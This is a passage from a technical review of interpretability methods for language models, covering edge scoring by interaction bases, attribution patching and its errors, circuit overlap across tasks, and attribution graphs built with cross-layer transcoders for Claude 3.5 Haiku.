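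The first four units tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. Few of the others had a clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but its weaker activations did not fit that description. The PCA units were about as interpretable as these units. Apart from the strong effects of position, the researchers could make little sense of the graph, and they found no evidence of modules.

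The small amount of data may have contributed to the GPT-2 result. Computing the Jacobians took about 24 GPU-hours for just 500 sequences. Bushnaq and colleagues could use 50,000 sequences for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, and there the LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because the graph would have been too dense for their purposes even if they could remove 90% of its edges instead of 80%.

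These experiments compare choices of units, so they cannot show whether weight edges or interaction edges are better. PCA was the only baseline, and both graphs used integrated gradients. The results show that interaction edges alone are not enough to produce modules. Wang's weight-based graph of the same model contained a community that mattered for copying, but its units were attention heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not cluster heads or ablate any cluster.

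### Why it failed

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions is wrong. Under superposition, no choice of axes can give each feature its own unit. The five features of the earlier pentagon would have to share two units. They had deliberately started with the simpler assumption, and they judged the features found by sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than their own.

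A reader of Apollo Research's summary of the work proposed another cause, which is that the gradient through an attention head almost vanishes when the head puts nearly all its weight on one token. One of the researchers doubted this, because evaluating gradients along the whole path from the baseline had given similar results.

The location of the units may also matter. In the GPT-2 graph, the units were directions in the activations entering and leaving each MLP block, and did not include the hidden neurons. Later evidence that these neurons form a sparse basis suggests that the graph left out the activations for which the model's own axes are most useful. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding the neurons to the graph.

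### What came after

A later essay from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, keeps the same aim despite the failure. It defines a model's features as the units that give the simplest graph of its computation, with the fewest edges and separate modules for separate jobs, and argues that a layer's activations alone cannot reveal these features. Suppose later layers use an object's colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on red and blue squares and circles would instead learn four units, such as "red square", because then only one has to be active at a time.

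In another of its examples, ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$, and only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output. The activations don't distinguish this direction from the others, but a reader pointed out that PCA on the gradients finds it immediately. Finding such directions is much harder when a layer computes tens of thousands of these functions on overlapping sets of neurons. The essay proposes using information from several layers at once or decomposing the weights directly, and Apollo Research turned to parameter decomposition.

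Other papers continued to study the freedom in the parameters. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) measures how the losses on two inputs vary together across all parameter settings that achieve nearly the same loss. This method groups inputs instead of units. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) combines learning coefficients with circuit analysis, because the coefficients can be computed automatically for every component but cannot identify what each component computes.

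Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report the most concrete result on a language model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split MLP weight matrices into components using the same two quantities as the interaction basis, the covariance of the activations entering a matrix and the covariance of the gradients at its output. They ranked the components by curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises on average when the weights change in a component's direction. Then they removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

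The model went from reciting 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly to reciting 3.4%. Its performance on logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of the original, but fell to 74–86% on questions answered from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The method therefore separates broad kinds of ability, but it ranks weight components rather than producing a graph with clusters.

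Merullo and colleagues also compared components chosen with data to components chosen from the weights alone, which the LIB experiments did not do. The weight-only edit kept each matrix's largest singular components. On the 7B model it did about as well as the edit that used data, with 3.0% of the memorised passages reproduced and a perplexity of 22.5. The model reproduced 17.5% of famous quotations after the weight-only edit and 16.1% after the edit that used data. Data made more difference in a 1B model, which reproduced 39.6% of the quotations after the weight-only edit and 27.7% after the edit that used data, at similar perplexity. Data also helped in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels. Both edits cut memorisation to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with data and only to 67.8% without.

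## Edges scored by their effect on one task

The edges of the local interaction basis measure how a unit changes the next layer, regardless of the task. Researchers who look for circuits instead choose one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and score each edge by how much the model's performance changes when they corrupt the signal it carries. The circuit is the small set of edges that is enough for the model to do the task when everything else is corrupted. These edges are linked to a capability more directly than any other interaction edges, because the capability is part of their definition.

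### Patching one edge

The method needs pairs of prompts. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) pair the normal prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with a plural verb such as "are", with the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". The task score $M$ is the probability of verbs that agree with the normal prompt minus the probability of verbs that don't.

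The units are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each unit's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can replace a single term. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, one runs the model on the normal prompt but gives $v$ the output that $u$ produced on the corrupted prompt. All other units still receive $u$'s normal output. The strength of the edge is the resulting change in $M$. This is activation patching. Unlike setting the edge to zero, it preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so an edge that carries only the information that there is a cabinet should score close to zero.

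GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these edges, and testing each one takes a separate run. ACDC (automated circuit discovery), an algorithm from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It corrupts one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output barely changes. Later tests are therefore run with the earlier deletions in place, but the number of runs still grows with the number of edges.

An edge's score also includes effects from later in the network. When $v$ receives a corrupted input, its output changes and reaches every later unit, so the score combines all the routes from $v$ to the model's output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, avoid this by patching one complete path from input to output at a time. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they recovered 97.5% of the units in the circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand but only 47.6% of its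 edges, so the two methods largely agreed on which units matter but not on how they connect.

### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v M .$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the source's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the task score with respect to the target's input on the normal prompt. Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

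Take the two neurons from the first section, where the source writes along $(2, 0, 1)$, the target reads along $(1, 5, -1)$, and the virtual weight is 1. Suppose the source's activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge changes the target's input by $-2 \times (2, 0, 1) = (-4, 0, -2)$. Suppose also that the target is a ReLU neuron with a value of 5 on the normal prompt, and that $M$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of its activation. The gradient at its input is then $0.5 \times (1, 5, -1) = (0.5, 2.5, -0.5)$, and the estimated effect is

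$$(-4)(0.5) + (0)(2.5) + (-2)(-0.5) = -1 .$$

Actually patching the edge would lower the target from 5 to 3 and $M$ by 1, so the estimate is exact in this case.

If we multiply the source's incoming weights by 4 and divide its writing vector by 4, its activations become 12 and 4, but it writes along $(0.5, 0, 0.25)$, so the change in the target's input is still $(-4, 0, -2)$. Rescaling the target the same way makes its reading vector $(4, 20, -4)$, but $M$ then rises by only 0.125 per unit of the target's activation, so the gradient is still $(0.5, 2.5, -0.5)$. The score stays at $-1$ in every case, but the virtual weight would be 0.25 after the first change alone and 4 after the second alone.

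Mixing a head's internal dimensions or rotating the residual stream doesn't change the score either. The score instead depends on an arbitrary choice of prompt pair. If the source's activation were 3 on both prompts, the edge would score zero however large its weight.

### Where the gradient fails

The estimate assumes that $M$ keeps changing at the same rate as on the normal prompt. If the target's value were 1 instead of 5, patching would lower its ReLU input to $-1$ and its output to 0. $M$ would fall by 0.5, but the estimate would still be $-1$. A worse error is to miss an effect entirely. Suppose the ReLU's input is $-1$ on the normal prompt and the source's corrupted activation is 6. Patching would raise the input to 2 and increase $M$ by 1, but the estimate would be zero because ReLU is flat at $-1$.

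The same weakness appears when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the gradient misses corruptions that would redirect the head. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from cancellation. For example, a unit might raise $M$ by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, and the unit looks unimportant. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This disrupts the cancellation but requires one backward pass per layer.

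Hanna and colleagues instead adapt integrated gradients to edges by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. In the example with the flat ReLU, suppose that only this source changes between the prompts. The ReLU is active at three of the five steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one, so the average gradient is 60% of its active value. The resulting estimate is 0.9, close to the true effect of 1.

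Averaging also helped in GPT-2 small. Its scores correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on all six tasks, and the plain gradient's correlation was always lower. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. The plain method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty after Hanna and colleagues removed units with no remaining inputs or outputs.

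### How accurate the estimates are

In the first results, from 2023, *edge attribution patching* beat ACDC at recovering known circuits on two of three tasks. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports that, on a small model that completes Python documentation, the method's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. A method can therefore pick useful edges while getting their strengths badly wrong. This matters more for clustering than for picking a circuit, because clustering uses the strengths.

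*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. It scored individual components, mainly attention heads, so the figures are only a guide to the error for edges. On the five components with the largest true effects, the plain estimate's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. The error was 15–22% on indirect object identification and 42–69% on recalling facts.

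Most of the error came from how the network downstream of the patched component responded. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the error, with a correlation of 0.04. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term that includes the later layers. Applying this correction in five steps reduced the error on indirect object identification in GPT-2 from 18.1% to 3.0%, similar to the 3.3% error of integrated gradients. In the same task, head L4H11, the previous-token head from the copying community in the weight graph, had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the plain estimate. The basic correction moved it to 12th.

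Neither approach solved factual recall, where errors of 32–64% remained after the five-step correction. Accuracy also varies between models doing similar work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares exact and estimated effects of layers in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, so checking the estimates in one model gives little evidence about their accuracy in another.

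Another way to judge the scores is to test the circuits they produce. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep the highest-scoring edges, corrupt the rest, and compute the circuit's faithfulness $f$, the share of the model's task score that it recovers. They do this for circuits of many sizes and measure

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. A perfect method would score 0. The table also includes information flow routes, which score an edge by how similar the source's message is to the target's input and use no task score.

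| Edge score | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
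| Gradient averaged over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Edges scored by their effect on the task did far better than edges scored by similarity, although both scores come from running the model. Finding a capability's edges evidently depends heavily on what is measured, not just on measuring interactions on data. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient methods, because they use the same kind of corruption as the test.

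Exact patching often performed worse than its gradient-based approximation. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss backups like those in Wang's copying community. The gradient methods can miss them too.

Later entries to the benchmark made small gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods reduced the score on multiple choice in Qwen to 0.04. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign when its designers resampled the data. It scored 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where the plain gradient scores 0.09.

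### The task comes first

The main objection to these edges is that the researcher has to choose a capability before scoring anything. The method finds the edges that the capability uses, but it cannot reveal a capability nobody thought to test. It also leaves the rest of the graph unorganised. If the task is verb agreement, for example, an edge that is irrelevant to it scores zero whether that edge is essential to arithmetic or does nothing.

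The capability a circuit is named for depends on the prompts used to find it. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit is for choosing the right name over a random name, rather than for producing the right name. Rewording the task can also change the circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had an average overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, model and kind of variation. For circuits of equal size, this means that two variants shared between 46% and 80% of their edges. Some circuits also failed to work on the other variant, in both directions.

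The objection is correct, so task-scored edges can only test capabilities that someone has already proposed. A researcher could still use them to check clusters found in other ways, for instance by testing whether a copying community from a weight graph contains the edges of a copying circuit. A researcher could also compute attributions for many varied prompts and then cluster the results, as the 2026 study of neuron communities did. This method requires choosing a collection of prompts instead of a task, and it still misses any capability that none of the prompts require.

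### Overlap between circuits

If capabilities had separate clusters, circuits for different tasks would share few units. Hanna and colleagues found that every pair of tasks in GPT-2 small had a unit overlap of at least 0.25, while edge overlap was often 0.05 to 0.15. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives a similar median edge overlap of 0.11 across tasks. The median was 0.15 between grammar tasks and 0.11 between a grammar task and one that tests the use of language, so the circuits provide little evidence of a separate grammar network.

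These figures are a problem for clustering. If each head belongs to only one cluster, tasks that use the same heads through different edges cannot each have their own cluster, no matter how accurately the edges are measured.

Circuits for different tasks overlap more when they are built from larger units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from the top 10% of components in Gemma-2 models, scored with averaged gradients, had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Above a small circuit size, removing a task's own circuit generally hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons had overlaps of at most 0.19, except for two sets of science questions that differ mainly in difficulty. Neurons therefore look like better units than whole components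 for separating capabilities.

Heads may separate better by task if one keeps only the most important. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that the strongest heads in Gemma-9B overlapped little across tasks, though the tasks shared weaker heads. *Beyond Patching* scores units in GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, using gradients averaged over paraphrases, without corrupted prompts. Nine heads in the first three layers mattered to all twelve tasks, while the heads specific to one task or family of tasks were in layers 7 to 11. Six of the seven heads specific to indirect object identification belonged to the circuit already known from manual work.

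Overlap alone cannot show whether two tasks use the same mechanism, because a few shared edges may matter more than the rest. A direct test is to run one task through the other task's circuit while corrupting everything else. Hanna and colleagues did this for naming a city's country and naming a word's category, whose circuits had a unit overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% as much performance on the country task as that task's own circuit did, but the country circuit recovered only 20% as much on the category task as the category circuit did. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to cluster tasks by how well their circuits transfer, so capabilities can be grouped even if they share units.

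### Other skills inside a task's circuit

A circuit can also contain edges unrelated to the intended skill, because ordinary text requires several skills at once and a method that preserves the model's output will keep them all. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, use the prompt "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 small continues with "question". Copying the earlier phrase "a question" supports that answer, but the rest of the context or knowledge of which words follow "a" might also support it.

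To separate the effect of a skill from the effects of the background text and the last token, Chen and colleagues make two altered versions of each text. One keeps the background but removes the skill, and the other keeps only the last token. They use ACDC to find a circuit for each of the three versions, and attribute a path to the skill only if it appears in the original's circuit and in neither of the others. They then keep the paths that pass this test in enough samples.

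Removing a few hundred of these paths changed the predicted token in almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths from the same circuits had much less effect. The selected paths therefore matter, but this does not prove that they carry only the target skill. The random paths were not matched for how often they appear in circuits, so part of the difference may arise because the selected paths are more common. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the skill paths alone cannot reproduce the model's output, which also depends on the other influences.

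### How much of the graph one prediction uses

Task circuits are small partly because a corrupted prompt leaves much of the computation unchanged. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) examines how many edges a model needs to predict the next word in ordinary text, without a corrupted prompt for comparison. It covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using inputs of one or two Wikipedia sentences.

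The s-Trace method treats every transfer of information by a head from one token to another as a separate edge, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a 100-token text. It scores each edge by the size of its message relative to all the messages entering the same node. Starting from the final prediction, it repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge it can reach, then sets all the other edges to zero.

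About 0.1% of the graph was enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40–60% of the probability in its full prediction. Recovering much more took about ten times as many edges. Rare words and less certain predictions required more of the graph.

However, the smallest useful subgraphs were not specific to the text. At 0.1% of the graph, about 80% of the edges were in the early and early-middle layers, and the components used for two random texts had an overlap of about 0.5. Most of this core appears to be shared across texts, like the early heads that all twelve tasks needed in GPT-2 small. An algorithm for finding capabilities in these subgraphs would have to discount the shared part first.

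Kervadec and colleagues scored edges by message size because patching millions of edges in models this large was impractical and ordinary text has no natural corrupted version. A large message need not affect the prediction, so a better score might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. Their measure of size, the sum of the absolute values of a message's coordinates, also changes if one rotates the residual stream, even though the model's behaviour does not. The 0.1% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many edges the top prediction needs, and the edges it counts do not necessarily all cause that prediction.

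## Attribution graphs and global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph traces a model's prediction of the next token back through its features to the words of the prompt. It needs only one ordinary prompt, whereas task-scored edges require a researcher to choose a task and write corrupted prompts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 commercial model, and for 18L, a small 18-layer research model. Each edge is a weight multiplied by an activation, so it combines the weight-based and interaction-based approaches. The team also tried to combine edges from many prompts into a single graph of the whole model.

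### Replacing the MLP blocks

It is hard to define an edge between two features on either side of an MLP block, because the signal passes through thousands of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features take over the work of all the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. At layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the imitated MLP output are

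$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training reduces the squared error of the imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

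Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. If the model itself works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it by hiding these steps.

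When the transcoder fully replaces the MLP blocks, 18L picks the same next token as before on only half of a set of moderately difficult test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues close this gap by adding each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original output exactly, but only because it includes these error constants, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

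### An edge that combines both definitions

With attention and normalization frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is one of these contributions:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source to the target. The direct route through the residual stream contributes the virtual weight,

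$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W^{s,\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\Big) \cdot W^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

which differs from the earlier formula only in adding up everything the source writes before the target's layer. The other routes go through attention heads, and their strength depends on the attention weights for that prompt.

In the earlier pair, the source writes along $(2, 0, 1)$, the target reads along $(1, 5, -1)$, and the virtual weight is 1. If the source's activation is 3 and both features are at the same token, the direct route contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$. If the target is at a later token, an attention head has to carry the signal there. If a head gives the source's token an attention weight of 0.5 and turns $(2, 0, 1)$ into $(0, 1, 0)$, which the target reads with strength 5, the edge is $3 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$. On a prompt where the attention weight is only 0.1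 and the source activation is the same, the edge between these two features is 1.5.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used the same product with single-layer transcoders. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "edge invariance" to mean that the weight stays constant across inputs. If a source strongly activates a target on one input, it should generally do so on another, unless other features now suppress the target.

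The graph includes only active features. This avoids the error in the earlier network with crossed weights, where scoring inputs to inactive targets favoured the wrong clusters.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To compute influence, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all paths between them. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by about 90% and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

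### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas a search for capabilities needs edges that hold across many. A virtual weight is a candidate for such an edge because it is the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games. Some of the strongest made sense, such as a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many of the other strong ones connected the feature to others with no clear relation to games.

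They attribute this to interference. In a larger sample of 1,000 features, they checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together on text outside the sample, but ranking edges by raw weight would still put many unused connections near the top.

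The remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on data. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Ameisen and colleagues credit to the 2024 transcoder work, is the average contribution of the direct route, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st} .$$

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

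$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st} .$$

In an invented example, a game-name feature has a threshold of 3.5 and three possible sources, over ten tokens. A board-game feature, with a virtual weight of 0.5, has activation 4 on the first token and 2 on the second. A common feature for informal writing, with a virtual weight of 0.1, has activation 30 on each of the first five tokens. A tax-law feature, with a virtual weight of 2, has activation 1 on the sixth, seventh and eighth. The game-name feature therefore receives a total input of 5 on the first token, 4 on the second, 3 on each of the next three, 2 on each of the three after that, and 0 on the last two. It is active only on the first two tokens, where its input exceeds the threshold.

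| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Board games | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.56 |
| Informal writing | 0.1 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

The tax-law feature has the largest weight, but both of its scores are zero because it is never active on the same token as the target. For board games, the ERA is $(4 + 2)/10 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and the TWERA is $(5 \times 4 + 4 \times 2)/9 \times 0.5 = 1.56$.

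The two scores also treat rare features differently. Adding 990 tokens on which none of these features are active would divide every ERA by 100 and leave every TWERA unchanged. Edges into rarely active features would therefore have little influence on a clustering by ERA, even if those features were essential to an uncommon capability.

Ranking the connections of the real game-name feature by TWERA kept the interpretable ones near the top, while many unrelated ones dropped out.

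### What rescaling does to the scores

Transcoder features have the same rescaling symmetry as ReLU neurons, except that the threshold must scale with the reading vector. Rescaling the source feature changes neither ERA nor TWERA. If we scale the board-game feature up by 4, its activations become 16 and 8 and its virtual weight becomes 0.125, but its ERA is still 0.30 and its TWERA is still 1.56.

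ERA and TWERA both depend on the target's scale, as simple gradient edges do. Doubling the scale of the game-name feature gives the board-game edge an ERA of 0.60 and a TWERA of 3.11. The sources for a given target keep the same order, but their edges all look stronger relative to edges into other features, which could change the clusters.

The transcoder's training does not fix the scale of a feature's activations, because the error term and the penalty depend only on each activation multiplied by its writing vector. For single prompts, the influence calculation removes the dependence on scale by normalising the edges into each target. A clustering based on ERA or TWERA would need the same normalisation.

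### Small weights and inhibition

The informal-writing feature has the smallest weight of the three but the largest TWERA, because it is so active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues report the same problem in 18L, where many extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores this way. TWERA therefore goes well beyond removing interference and changes which connections look important.

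The high score is partly justified because the informal-writing feature supplies most of the target's input. But it is equally active on three tokens where the target is inactive, so it cannot account for the difference, whereas the board-game feature can. A score averaged only over the target's active tokens does not distinguish background support from the signal that determines whether the target becomes active.

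A worse problem is that the score can miss inhibition. Suppose a fourth feature, for cooking, has a virtual weight of $-4$ and keeps the game-name feature off whenever a recipe mentions playing with flavours. The two are never active together, so the cooking feature scores zero, just like the tax-law feature. But removing the cooking feature would turn the game-name feature on, while removing the tax-law feature would change nothing on this data. Attribution graphs for single prompts can miss inhibition too, because by default they omit inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a set of "can't answer" features, and the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find this circuit.

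Attribution captures inhibition when the target feature stays active. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. On one token after an inner pair of brackets closed, the main excitatory feature contributed 314% of the bracket feature's activation, and negative contributions, mostly from a closing-bracket feature, cancelled the excess. Later work on a one-layer model scored connections for effectiveness and helpfulness instead.

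### The addition graph

Restricting the set of features also reduces interference, without changing the weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features were interpretable.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some of the features respond to one of the numbers, for instance to its last digit or approximate size. Others act like entries in an addition table, for example the entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These promote features for properties of the answer, such as "ends in 5" or "is about 92", which together produce 95.

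The table entries are necessary because a feature applies its nonlinearity to a sum of inputs. If a feature received separate inputs from the two numbers and was active on both 1+4 and 2+3, those inputs would be large enough in total to activate it on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 too. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot be computed in one step. The virtual weights connect table entries to these answer features across the whole range of sums, so the graph describes small-number addition in Haiku generally, not just one example.

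This is probably the best evidence that virtual weights can describe a capability, but it depends on data to select the units. A researcher also had to choose addition as the task first, as with the task-scored edges. The filter keeps inhibitory weights that TWERA would erase, but it can also keep interference between two features that are each active on some sums but never on the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues interpreted the graph by eye, so this does not test whether an algorithm would cluster these weights into anything useful.

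### What the interventions confirmed

To test the graph for 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their usual activation and observed how the other features changed. Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 also suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5. The features for the sum's approximate size were largely unaffected, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the approximate-size features had the opposite pattern of effects, so the model's addition uses two partly separate mechanisms.

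The wrong answers are less informative than they seem. The answer 98 is consistent with the model losing the 6 and adding 9 to 9. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the researchers suppress the 9, and the model answered 91.

In a broader test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation size or its direct edge to the output did.

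Some of this agreement comes from the method. Because the interventions also freeze attention, changing a source almost automatically changes its direct targets as the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the knock-on effects really test the graph. They also tested the graphs fairly leniently in their case studies, since they chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

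The local replacement model's predictions become less accurate over more layers. The researchers made the same small change to this model and to 18L, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the errors compounded with each further layer. The direction of the response deteriorated gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is partly because the local replacement model freezes the normalization factors, which would respond to the change in the real model. The 0.72 correlation therefore overstates the reliability of a path of many edges.

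### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they cannot explain why a head attends to a particular token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph shows that features for "Sally" lead to the prediction "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". The graph is missing the connection through an induction head's keys, which Wang's weight-based graph of GPT-2 captured for this same copying capability.

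Ge and colleagues recover this part by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They can do this because the score is the product of a query and a key, each a sum of feature contributions. In a sentence where GPT-2 small repeats "WebM", a head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The pairs that contribute most join a feature for "Web" at the current token with features at "M" that indicate the previous token was "Web". But each contribution has two sources, so it does not fit into a graph of ordinary edges, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

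### Grouping nodes by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combined them by hand into "supernodes", groups of features that play the same role on the prompt. For example, when 18L completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They form one supernode because all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

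The researchers tried to automate this grouping by clustering the features' writing vectors, which come from the weights, and by clustering the graph's own edges. Neither method produced the full range of groups they needed. Part of the difficulty is that modularity and the n-cut group units with strong edges to one another, whereas supernodes mostly contain units with similar edges to everything else. For example, the three "digital" features could form a good supernode without any edges between them.

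Supernodes are also specific to a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A cluster for saying "during" would have to combine features that are rarely active together, and larger transcoders split concepts even more finely. Averaging edges over many prompts does not solve this, because two features that do the same job on different prompts may not interact at all.

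Software has made the manual work easier but has not replaced it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but users create and label the supernodes themselves. Users of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, also define the clusters themselves and can then intervene on a whole cluster at once.

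### Grouping nodes automatically

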